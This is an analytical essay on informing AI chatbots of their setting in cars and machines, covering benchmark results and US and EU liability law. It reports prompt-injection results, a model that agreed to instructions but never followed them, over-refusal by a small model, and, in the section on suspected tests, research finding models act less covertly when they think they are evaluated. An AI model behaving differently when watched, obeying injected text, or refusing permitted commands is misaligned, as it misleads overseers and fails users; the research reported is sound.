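The simplest way to tell a model where it is running is a fixed line in the system prompt, such as "You are speaking aloud in a car, and the person may be driving." It needs no sensors and reveals nothing about anyone. With this line, a model can put the vital part of an answer first, avoid asking people to look at a picture, and guide a meditation without telling them to close their eyes. But the line stays the same whether the car is travelling at 110 km/h or parked in a garage, and whether the model is talking to the driver or a child in the back.

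A live signal is more precise. Software in the car adds current facts to each request, perhaps "moving, driver speaking, rear seat occupied". The model can then give a short answer on the motorway and save the full one for a charging stop. This works only if the carmaker cooperates.

A model can also guess from the conversation that it is being used in a car. In the simulator experiment by Bond and colleagues, one driver asked CARA, "can I actually overtake this vehicle ahead?" and another wanted dashcam footage of somebody else's driving. A chatbot on a phone that isn't connected to the car could use remarks like these as clues. But another driver's question, about the penalty for running a red light, could just as easily come from someone at home with a letter from the police, and a question about mortgages gives no sign that the person asking is driving.

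The developer can also train a model for one setting, so that it behaves suitably there without relying on the prompt. This makes sense for an assistant that only runs in a loader. It is harder for a general chatbot, because the same model also serves people at desks.

General safety training doesn't automatically cover driving. *DriveSafe* (Kumar, Tapwal and Maple, 2026) lists 129 risks for driving assistants, with one unsafe request for each. Six models refused between 19% and 58% of the requests in the technical category. All six were small or are now old. Refusal is also a crude measure, because some questions the paper treats as potentially harmful, such as "Can I overtake on the right if the left lane is blocked?", are better answered by explaining the rule.

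### The argument for telling the model

The case for telling a model where it is running has four premises:

1. How much harm a reply does depends on where somebody hears it.
2. Judging some of that harm requires understanding what the reply means.
3. Models reliably change their behaviour when the deployer tells them the setting.
4. The benefits of telling them exceed the costs.

### Whether the setting changes the harm

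The easiest premise to defend is that a model should know where it is running. "Close your eyes and breathe out slowly" is good advice for someone on a sofa but dangerous for someone driving on a motorway. The right response to a command also depends on context. Afroze and colleagues point out that a request to unlock a car's doors calls for a different decision when the car is parked than when it is moving at motorway speed.

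The best measurements come from advice on health and money. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular person whose profile a professional had written. For the most vulnerable people, the average rating of the same answers fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For the least vulnerable, it stayed about the same for health advice and rose slightly for financial advice.

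No experts checked o3's ratings, and the study varied who the user was, not where they were. Still, it suggests how testers could misjudge a chatbot's replies to a driver. A tester who reads them at a desk, with no mention of driving, will probably rate the meditation as safe. The ratings for the least vulnerable people also show that context can justify less caution, as it might for a passenger.

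### Whether judging the harm takes understanding

A car can limit volume without processing what is said, but telling a real warning from a line in a story requires interpreting the conversation.

However, a deployer could leave the chatbot uninformed about the setting and have a second model check each reply against rules for cars. The second premise therefore supports telling some model about the setting, but not necessarily the chatbot.

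Checking models don't always follow local rules. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to judge requests under different written safety policies. One policy classed every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. In one set of requests, the models should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow these policies, but they changed only about 5% on average.

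When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and kept the same definitions, the models changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most of them also correctly followed an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. The models could evidently apply a new rule, but had trouble when it conflicted with what they had been trained to treat as safe.

A rule against inviting drivers to close their eyes may be more like the ball-sports rule, since it contradicts little that a model has learned. A rule that relaxes the usual limits for adults and tightens them for children may be harder to enforce. Irrelevant material can also change a checker's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five safety filters and found that adding a single harmless, irrelevant document flipped some verdicts. A car assistant that looks up pages of the owner's manual would add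 documents all the time.

Even a perfect checker acts only after the chatbot has written something. Blocking the reply or requesting another leaves the driver waiting. A chatbot that is told from the start that it is running in a car can begin its reply by telling the driver to pull over.

### Whether models act on what they are told

Most strong models follow most system prompts. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 499 scenarios in which a user asked for something the system prompt ruled out. On average, the models kept to the system prompt 84.6% of the time, with GPT-5.4 at 98.3% and Qwen 3 at 60.4%. Most people in cars won't be trying to get round the rules. When the user's request didn't conflict with the system prompt, the average was 96.6%, which still leaves about one failure in thirty.

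Wording made a large difference. In a set of 99 direct conflicts, models followed a plainly stated rule 78.3% of the time. Adding clauses, such as one telling models to ignore attempts to override the rule, raised this to 93.2%. When the prompt also specified the exact refusal, the score was 85.0%, partly because models also had to get the refusal right.

Compliance also depended on the type of rule. Models kept to permitted subjects and opinions 93.8% of the time. When the system prompt required them to include certain details from a record and the user wanted those details left out, they included them only 68.7% of the time. A carmaker might tell its assistant always to include the manual's warnings, and a driver might then ask for "just the short version". These results suggest that the assistant would often leave the warnings out.

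A chatbot that reads messages aloud also takes in text from strangers. McCauley and colleagues hid instructions in emails, web pages and other material that the models had to read. On average, the models resisted these instructions 69.6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of them. An email containing "The car is now parked" could mislead a weaker model about its setting.

Deployers can't solve these problems by writing longer prompts. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models had to write short essays while following 10 to 160 simple rules. With 80 or more rules, almost no essay followed all of them. A model's promise to follow an instruction is also weak evidence that it will. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports that in all ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, agreed to an instruction about how to carry out a task but never followed it. A chatbot in a car may likewise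 agree to keep its answers brief while the user is driving, then talk for two minutes.

One part of Afroze and colleagues' test of voice commands is closer to the situation in a car. They gave the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the same 202 commands with three kinds of guidance.

| Guidance | Correct decisions | Commands wrongly carried out | Commands wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of possible responses only | 29.2% | 3 of 161 | 37 of 41 |
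| General advice on vehicle safety | 28.2% | 0 of 161 | 41 of 41 |
| Detailed rules | 40.1% | 6 of 161 | 17 of 41 |

With general advice about safety, the model did nothing dangerous, but it wasn't useful either, refusing even to set the temperature in a parked car. Detailed rules made it much more useful, but it also carried out more commands that it shouldn't have. With the same detailed rules, GPT-4o and two Gemini models made the correct decision 83% to 89% of the time. Afroze and colleagues didn't test those models with the other kinds of guidance, so it isn't clear how much the rules helped them.

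Models may also make too little use of the context they are given. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues included as many as five facts about the user with each question. The safety rating for the most vulnerable people rose from about 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the rating made without considering their circumstances.

The third premise is therefore true of the best models most of the time. That is a good reason to tell them the setting, but not to make that the only safeguard. None of these tests measured whether telling a model that the listener is driving makes its spoken replies shorter, calmer or safer.

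### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

How a model responds when a deployer tells it where it is running depends partly on what its developer has trained it to do. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes default behaviours that deployers or users can change, and acknowledges that these "will not work for all users and contexts". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes style guidance for bullet points, code and spoken conversation, with the goal of "clarity and usability", but that goal doesn't specify how much a driver should hear at once. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A chatbot's inability to tell whether a car is moving is one such limit.

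Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) gives considerable weight to deployers' descriptions of the setting. For example, if a user claims to be a nurse and asks about overdoses, Claude should be more willing to answer when the system prompt describes an assistant for intensive-care teams, and more hesitant when it describes a coding assistant. With no system prompt, Claude should assume that it is probably talking to a software developer. That is a sensible guess when people use a model directly, but a poor one for a voice app that a careless deployer has launched without a prompt. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

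### What it costs to tell the model

The strongest objection is that limits outside the model may be enough. Ordinary code enforces them the same way every time, and engineers keep finding more rules that it can enforce. Bouchekir and colleagues convert a carmaker's written policy into checkable rules at the start of a conversation, and *Policy as Code* (2026) builds such rules into the model's tools, so the model doesn't have to attend to them. Nobody has measured how much harm remains with such limits in place. A carmaker that trusts its prompt might also leave out the code.

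This is a good objection to relying on the model, but a weaker one to telling it where it is running. A fixed line in the prompt takes almost no effort to add, and limits outside the model do little about wrong answers. The two measures also work well together, because each rule that engineers move into code shortens the prompt, and models follow short prompts better.

The context may also be false or out of date. A car might still report a child in the back after the family has dropped her at school. A driver who wants a rude persona might claim to be parked. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how information about a user's life can also mislead a model into treating a harmful request as legitimate.

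One solution is to require better evidence for relaxing a limit than for tightening one. If the car reports 108 km/h and the speaker says "I'm parked", the model should use the car's reading. If the car reports that it is parked and the speaker says "I'm on the motorway", the model should assume that the sensor is wrong. Live readings should also expire after a few seconds, so that the model doesn't rely on old ones if the connection is lost.

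Loss of privacy is a more serious drawback. A record of who was in a car, when, and how fast it was going could interest an insurer, an employer or a former partner. Conversations reveal a lot even without sensors. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) describes how researchers used each user's earlier chats to assemble a health profile with twelve kinds of information. Live data about children and passengers would expose people who never agreed to use the chatbot.

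For most purposes, a model needs to be told only whether the person speaking is controlling a moving vehicle or machine. The car can work this out from its own sensors and send a yes or no, without its speed, its location or a picture of the cabin. Sending information about children by default is harder to justify, but a parent could choose to allow it.

The last objection is that a model told to be careful may withhold urgent help. The small model that refused all 41 reasonable commands shows how this could happen. The results for emergencies are more encouraging. GPT-4o and the two Gemini models recognised all 16 emergencies in Afroze and colleagues' test, while Llama 3.1 8B missed four and Llama 3.2 3B missed eight. But with 16 cases, a perfect score is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 17%. Recognising an emergency is also easier than giving good advice about it.

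### When a model suspects a test

A model that can tell that it is running in a car may also be able to tell when it is being tested as a car assistant. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could sort records of conversations and tasks into tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

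Recognising a test can change what a model does. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that OpenAI's models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning included the idea that they were being tested. Anthropic wants Claude to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but that doesn't guarantee it will.

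These experiments weren't about cars, and a chatbot has little obvious reason to give short replies in a test and long ones on the road. But a test script is easy to recognise if the car's speed is constant and the driver never says "um". Engineers could replay signals and speech from real drives, with the drivers' permission, and compare the replies with those the same model gives on the road. They could also run each conversation with and without the line about the car to see whether it has any effect.

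### A driver with chest pain

Suppose a driver says, "I've got this tight pain in my chest and my arm feels odd." A chatbot might reasonably ask someone at a desk how long the pain has lasted and mention heartburn, a strained muscle and a heart attack as possible causes. But a driver who hears "heartburn" first may decide to keep going, and could kill someone else if they pass out at 110 km/h.

A model that knows the speaker is driving should tell them to pull over as soon as it is safe and call emergency services. It should wait until the car has stopped to ask questions. If it can place calls, it should offer to place this one. ChatGPT in CarPlay can't control other apps, so it should tell the driver to call through the phone's own assistant, and it must not imply that help is coming.

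A model that doesn't know the setting can say, "If you're driving, pull over as soon as it's safe. Call emergency services now." The first sentence delays someone on a sofa by about four seconds. Since this wording works whether or not the person is driving, a lack of vehicle data doesn't justify withholding help. A deployer's instructions don't either, since under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should direct people to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever the system prompt says.

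### A horror story with a child in the car

If a passenger asks for a horror story while a child sits in the back, the child might be frightened, and the driver might react to something in the story. The model should deal with these two risks separately.

For the driver's sake, a story told in a moving car should have no sudden screams, sirens or lines that sound like driving instructions. It can still be frightening. For example, a slow story about a lighthouse keeper who counts one too many footsteps on the stairs is unlikely to make the driver brake.

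Deciding what suits the child is harder. A seat sensor can't tell a nervous six-year-old from a twelve-year-old who loves horror, and it may mistake a heavy bag for a child. Refusing would override a parent who knows the child well. The model could ask once, "Should I keep it mild for younger listeners?", and accept an adult's answer. If the child asks for the story, the model should tell a mild one without checking, since a child can't really give permission on a parent's behalf. This requires the car to recognize from the voice who is speaking.

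### A phone in a pocket

Someone wearing earbuds talks to a chatbot on a phone in their pocket. They may be washing up, cycling or driving a van, and the conversation is the model's only evidence of which.

Guessing from conversation whether someone is driving is less reliable than it seems. Suppose 5% of voice conversations involve someone who is driving, and that drivers mention a junction or another car in 20% of their conversations, while everyone else does so in 1% of theirs. Of every 10,000 conversations, 100 would then include such a mention from a driver and 95 would include one from someone else. The chance that a person who mentions a junction or another car is driving would be only about 51%.

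A 51% chance that someone is driving is too low to justify refusing to tell them a long story, but it is more than enough reason to ask "Are you driving?" before a guided meditation. If they say yes, the model should assume they are driving for the rest of the conversation unless they say they have stopped.

### A passenger in a driverless taxi

Passengers in a driverless taxi don't have to watch the road, so they can safely read a long answer or look at pictures even when the car is moving fast. A model that treats speed as a sign of danger would give them short answers unnecessarily.

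The taxi company can solve this by telling the model, in a fixed line, that the user is a passenger and that nobody in the car is driving. Guessing from the conversation would be dangerous, because a Tesla owner using Full Self-Driving may also say "The car's driving itself" but still has to supervise and be ready to take over. If the model can't tell which car it is in, it should assume that the speaker may have to drive.

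Wrong answers can still hurt a taxi passenger. If the taxi stops in a live traffic lane and the passenger asks whether to get out, the model should direct them to the company's support line rather than invent a procedure.

### What to do when the model can't tell

A useful default depends on how much each precaution burdens users and how much harm it prevents. Let *p* be the chance that the user is in control of a vehicle or machine, *h* the harm that a precaution would prevent if they are, and *c* the burden on the user if they are not. The precaution is worth taking when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. This requires *p* to be above about 1% if *h* is 100 times *c*, and above one-third if *h* is twice *c*.

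Some precautions are only a small inconvenience to users who aren't driving, such as beginning with "If you're driving, pull over", putting the most important part of a spoken answer first, and leaving fake emergencies out of stories. A model in voice mode should take these precautions whenever it can't rule out that the user is driving. Refusing a subject or limiting every answer to ten seconds inconveniences other users much more and needs better evidence. In typed conversations, the model can usually assume that the user isn't driving, though a driver who types is in more danger than one who uses voice.

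The model should ask about the setting only when the answer would substantially change its reply, because a question takes some of a driver's attention. An excavator operator with a colleague standing beside the tracks could truthfully answer no to "Are you driving?", so it would be better to ask, "Are you driving or running a machine?"

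## Who is responsible for what

A chatbot can ask whether someone is driving, but it can't add a mute button to the steering wheel or give a courier more time between deliveries. Several companies and people control these things, and each can say that someone else was responsible for preventing the danger.

Anyone who helps to create a risk and can foresee it should reduce it if they can reasonably do so. A carmaker that offers a rude chatbot persona at motorway speed meets all three conditions. A mobile network that carries the conversation doesn't meet the third, because it has no practical way to make the replies safer.

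Under a well-known test in American law, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a carmaker would spend $500,000 on disabling rude personas in moving cars, and 100,000 drivers would each have paid $10 to keep them. The total cost is $1.5 million. American transport officials value a life at roughly $13 million, and at that figure the precaution is worthwhile if it has more than about a 12% chance of preventing one death. Nobody has measured that chance, but 12% doesn't seem a demanding threshold for a large fleet over several years.

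### What each party knows and should pass on

| Party | What it knows or controls best | What it should tell others |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, and test results for each version of the model | Deployer: known failures, and notice of new versions |
| Carmaker or machine maker | Sensors, loudspeakers, persona menu and permitted actions | Developer: the setting and any incidents. Owner: what each update changes |
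| App platform | Which apps may use the car's screen, and on what terms | App's deployer: when the car reports a bad moment to speak |
| Employer | Schedules, training and rules at work | Workers: when not to use a chatbot. Manufacturer: near misses |
| Driver or operator | Their own tiredness, and what is happening around them | Anyone borrowing the vehicle: which persona is on. Employer or manufacturer: faults |

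A company that publishes a small general model can fairly say that it can't foresee every use, such as somebody else later putting the model in an excavator. That is a poor argument for Google or xAI, whose chatbots come with cars. A developer should also warn the carmaker before replacing a model, because tests on the old version may reveal little about the new one.

The carmaker can reduce the most risk for the least money. One software update can cap the volume or block a function in every car, whereas a driver would have to take equivalent precautions on every journey. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called a party in this position the "cheapest cost avoider".

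As platforms, Apple and Google could require conversational apps to stop talking when they receive a signal. OpenAI is the developer and deployer of ChatGPT in CarPlay, so it can't pass its duties to an intermediary. When a phone has no link to the car, the app's deployer has to do most of this work itself.

An employer adds to the risk if it expects drivers to deal with messages between stops. Telling them to "use Gemini responsibly" doesn't help much if their schedule leaves no time to park. In the case of the jammed conveyor, the employer should already have written and taught the procedure for isolating the power. American workplace safety rules generally require this, even if the employer has bought a chatbot that can explain repairs.

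Only the driver can notice that they are exhausted, or choose to stop talking because a cyclist ahead is wobbling. But a driver can't know how often the model's advice about warning lights is bad unless somebody tells them.

These duties overlap. If the carmaker leaves out the volume cap, the driver should still turn the sound down, but the carmaker remains responsible for the omission even if the driver does so.

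### Recalls in the United States

No federal vehicle standard covers what a chatbot says, but NHTSA can still order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. In an enforcement bulletin on automated safety technology, NHTSA (2016) considered software in a car, including later updates, to be vehicle equipment. It also said that a design that fails to guard against "reasonably foreseeable driver distraction or error" may be an unreasonable risk, even if nobody has yet been hurt.

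This reasoning could apply to a chatbot that shouts at drivers, but the bulletin has no legal force and left open when a phone app counts as vehicle equipment. NHTSA's authority is therefore clearer for Grok in a Tesla than for ChatGPT on a dashboard-mounted phone.

Tesla has twice withdrawn entertainment software from moving cars after NHTSA intervened. It first withdrew Passenger Play, which let people play some games on the central screen while the car was moving, once they had pressed a button to confirm that they were passengers. NHTSA's *Tesla Passenger Play* (2023), which closed the investigation, covers 580,121 cars and lists one complaint and no crashes. On about a third of the trips on which people used the feature, the car logged someone playing while it was moving with nobody detected in the front passenger seat.

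NHTSA concluded that many drivers will ignore on-screen notices, and that technical controls need to prevent activities such as playing games in a moving car. It did not determine whether the games were a safety defect. Tesla had already disabled them at NHTSA's request, and the update reached 97% of the cars within a month. The report dates the withdrawal to 21 December 2022, but this must be a slip for 2021, because a letter NHTSA sent to Tesla in January 2022 describes the games in the past tense (NHTSA, 2022).

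The second case involved Boombox, which let owners play sounds through the external loudspeaker that warns pedestrians of a quiet electric car. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-063* (2022), Tesla recalled 578,607 cars and disabled Boombox in Drive, Neutral and Reverse. Tesla decided on the recall about a year after NHTSA first requested information, and had argued until then that the feature was legal. A second recall extended the fix to cars moving under Summon, Tesla's remote parking feature, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-235*.

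Boombox is a limited precedent for chatbots. It was a legal problem because its sounds could obscure a warning that a federal standard requires, not because they might startle the driver. A chatbot's voice inside the cabin breaks no equivalent standard, so NHTSA would have to show a defect. Passenger Play is a closer precedent, but its games used a screen, which NHTSA's distraction guidelines cover, and a voice doesn't need one. Both cases show that a carmaker can quickly and cheaply switch off a feature in moving cars.

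### Lawsuits in American courts

An injured person can sue under state law without waiting for NHTSA to act. In a negligence claim, they must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. In a product liability claim, they usually argue that the design was unsafe or the warnings were inadequate. The details vary by state.

Courts have disagreed about whether an app's maker owes a duty to people hurt by a driver using it. In a California case that ended in 2018, a family sued Apple after a driver using FaceTime, its video-calling app, hit their car and killed their daughter. They argued that Apple had patented a way to lock the app for drivers but hadn't used it. The appeals court held that Apple owed them no duty and that its design was not closely enough connected to the crash to count as a legal cause. In 2022, Georgia's Supreme Court ruled in a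 case about a driver who hit another car, allegedly after using a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed while driving at over 100 mph. It held that the company's duty to design against foreseeable risks could extend to such misuse.

A persona that a carmaker offers to drivers seems closer to the speed filter than to FaceTime, because the carmaker knows where they will use it. The law on ordinary conversation through a phone is harder to predict.

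Companies may also argue that a chatbot's words are speech rather than a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a boy's suicide, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Under that approach, a claim that a chatbot kept talking while the driver braked would be easier to bring than a claim that its insults were too cruel.

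Traffic law does little to limit drivers' conversations with chatbots. Most states forbid drivers to hold a phone but generally allow hands-free use. A driver can therefore talk to Grok for an hour without breaking these laws, although police can still charge a driver whose driving is careless during the conversation.

### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces a law from 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it will apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 law will still cover earlier products. Under the new directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

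The text that the European Parliament and Council adopted treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. It also lists voice assistants that control products among the services that can count as components. If Grok opens the glovebox in a Tesla, it is therefore probably a component of the car, and an injured person could seek compensation from both Tesla and xAI.

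A carmaker doesn't become responsible for other companies' software just by making a connection possible, so supporting CarPlay probably doesn't make it liable for ChatGPT. But the directive gives the example of a manufacturer that presents its television as including a video app, which the buyer has to download from another company. The manufacturer is still liable for the app's defects. A carmaker that advertises "ChatGPT on board" could be in a similar position.

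The new rules may also cover cars already on the road. If an update changes what a product does in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and increases the danger, the directive treats the modified product as newly released. An update that lets a chatbot operate the steering might qualify, but one that adds a humorous persona probably wouldn't unless it could be shown to increase the risk of a crash.

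How the directive applies to wrong answers is less clear, because it does not count information as a product. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed health advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A model developer could argue that a chatbot telling a driver to ignore the oil light is the same kind of error. The best reply is that a newspaper prints a fixed text, while a chatbot produces its answer by running software, and that software is defective. This reply seems stronger than the developer's argument, but no court has yet tested it under the new directive.

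The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. A child who hears a chatbot's sexual remarks might have a claim if they develop a diagnosed anxiety disorder, but not if they are just upset for an evening.

### The AI Act and machinery law

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some safety components of regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act. According to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026.

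Under the new wording, an AI system used only for convenience or user assistance, with no bearing on safety, isn't a safety component, but any system whose failure would endanger people is one, whatever the company calls it. A chatbot that only discusses football is a convenience. One that sets the height limit keeping an excavator's boom away from power lines is hard to describe that way. Because the definition depends on what happens if the system fails, it misses hazards from systems that work as designed, such as a persona meant to insult drivers. The car safety standards have the same gap.

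Most of the act's requirements do not apply directly even to a high-risk system in a car. Cars are on a list of products, called Section B, for which lawmakers preferred to put AI rules into the existing vehicle laws. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to the same list. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the act's technical duties for high-risk AI will therefore not apply directly to machines.

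The Machinery Regulation covers loaders and conveyors and is due to apply from January 2027. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to it, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers may therefore have to follow the regulation's general safety requirements for about a year and a half before the AI requirements apply.

This approach weakens one of the act's most useful duties. Under the amended act, if a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give the company technical access for testing. That is close to what a model developer should tell a carmaker. But the provision doesn't apply directly to cars or machinery, and it isn't among those that the Commission must copy into the machinery rules. A provider can also avoid the duty by stating clearly that nobody may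 turn its system into a high-risk one.

Separate rules for general-purpose models fill part of the gap. Developers must give companies that build on their models documentation of what the models can and can't do. But most open-source models are exempt, and the documentation can describe a model's limits in general terms without covering how it behaves in a noisy cab.

Employers also have a duty under the AI Act, which calls organisations that use AI at work "deployers". A haulage firm whose drivers use Gemini must take measures to support their understanding of AI, considering the setting in which they use it, but it doesn't have to guarantee that any driver reaches a particular level. EU workplace law separately requires employers to assess risks to their staff, and this assessment should cover talking to a chatbot while driving.

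### No known case about a chatbot's speech to a driver

As of early December 2026, no lawsuit or official investigation over what a chatbot said to a driver appears to have become public. A claim could have been settled privately or be under way without publicity.

The closest cases concern other products or other harms. ABC News' *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode* (2026) describes a claim against Tesla and the driver of a car that crashed into the woman's home. Two state attorneys general are suing several of Elon Musk's companies over Grok, but those suits concern sexualised images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Courts have therefore had little chance to consider how the usual defences would apply to a chatbot in a car.

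### Three defences

Tesla labels Grok's navigation feature as beta, and Google does the same with Gemini Live in cars. By using the label, a company shows that it foresaw failures, and it could have limited the trial to parked cars. The company can correctly argue that the label warns users to expect mistakes and that no amount of testing finds every rare failure, but pedestrians never agreed to take part in the test.

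Regulators don't treat "beta" as an exemption. NHTSA's *Investigation PE25012*, into traffic violations such as driving through red lights, covers about 2.9 million Teslas that have had either the "Beta" or the "Supervised" version of Full Self-Driving. Its *Investigation PE24031*, into how the system performs in poor visibility, also covers both versions. Under the EU directive, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The label should affect who is responsible when a driver relies on an answer after a clear warning not to, but it doesn't protect other people whom that driver hits.

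A company might instead say that the driver chose the persona. This defence has some force, because a driver who selects Unhinged mode should expect it to swear. Adults can also listen to foul-mouthed comedians on the motorway, and few people think the radio station should pay if they crash.

However, the driver chose only the persona's style, not what it would say or when. Unlike a comedian on the radio, the persona can respond to a missed exit and demand an answer. The carmaker also decided to let it run when the car isn't in Park, and people in other cars had no say. Under the EU directive, a driver's own fault can reduce the compensation the driver receives, but it can't reduce what the manufacturer owes to an injured cyclist. The defence is therefore much stronger against a claim by the driver than against a claim by anyone else.

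The broadest defence is that the driver is always responsible. Drivers have a duty to watch the road, they can usually mute a chatbot, and they might take less care if they expected a company to pay for their mistakes. This defence may defeat a claim over an ordinary conversation about football that the driver began and could have ended.

But a driver's responsibility doesn't remove the manufacturer's. NHTSA's bulletin quotes a 1975 court decision that the law's protection "was not limited to careful drivers who fastidiously observed speed limits". NHTSA's *Investigation EA22002* found that, in certain circumstances, the controls and warnings of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. Tesla recalled every car equipped with Autopilot, even though drivers were supposed to supervise it. Under the EU directive, manufacturers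 should also allow for machine users' lapses of concentration. The defence that the user was responsible is weakest when a chatbot startles them, because flinching is involuntary.

### A crash after an abusive outburst

Suppose Lena has set the chatbot in her new car to a rude persona. While driving at 108 km/h, she asks for the quickest way home, and the chatbot shouts that her children deserve a mother who can read a map. The traffic ahead is stopping, but Lena brakes late and hits a motorcyclist, Omar, who sues the carmaker and the model developer.

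Omar first has to prove what the chatbot said and when. The developer may have a record of the conversation, but it may not be linked to the car. Tesla says this is the case for Grok. Under the EU directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. This doesn't help if the company never kept a record and no law required it to. A carmaker could solve the problem with a recorder that holds the last minute of the chatbot's speech inside the car and saves it only after a crash.

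Omar then has to show that the product was defective. The EU test is whether it was as safe as the public at large may expect, so Lena's taste for insults doesn't decide whether it was defective. If the carmaker's system prompt told the model to be cruel, the developer can argue that the defect came from the carmaker's instructions. If the prompt told the model to stay polite and it didn't, the developer would find it harder to avoid liability.

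Causation is probably the hardest part. Suppose Lena could first see the stopped traffic from 115 metres away, and her car slows by 7 metres per second every second once she brakes. The car's data recorder shows that she took 2.2 seconds to brake. The other two braking times in the table are guesses about what she would have done.

| What Lena hears | Time before she brakes | Result |
|---|---|---|
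| Nothing | 1.5 s | Stops about 6 metres short |
| A polite reply | 1.9 s | Hits Omar at 34 km/h |
| The insult | 2.2 s | Hits Omar at 53 km/h |

If these guesses are right, talking at that moment caused the crash and the insult made Omar's injuries worse, so he would have been hit even if the chatbot had been polite. His lawyers might do better to argue that the chatbot should have been silent in slowing traffic than that it should have been kind. The evidence that conversation slows drivers' responses is also stronger than the evidence that cruel words do.

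The carmaker's lawyers would say that Lena is slow to brake or was thinking about something else. Even if a good experiment found that such insults delay one driver in three, that alone wouldn't show that Lena was one of them. In an American civil case, Omar generally has to show that the chatbot more likely than not contributed. He would need evidence about Lena herself, such as her testimony or a cabin video that shows her turning to the screen just after the insult.

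Omar's position would be somewhat better in the EU. If proving the link is excessively difficult for technical or scientific reasons, a court must presume it once he shows that it is likely, although the companies can try to rebut the presumption. A court must also presume the link if the damage is typical of the defect, but it would judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, and there don't seem to be any yet.

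Lena could sue too, if she was hurt. She would face the same problem of proof, and the carmaker could point out that she chose the persona and wasn't watching the traffic. She may also be the only witness to what the chatbot said, and if Omar sues her as well, she has an obvious reason to blame the chatbot.
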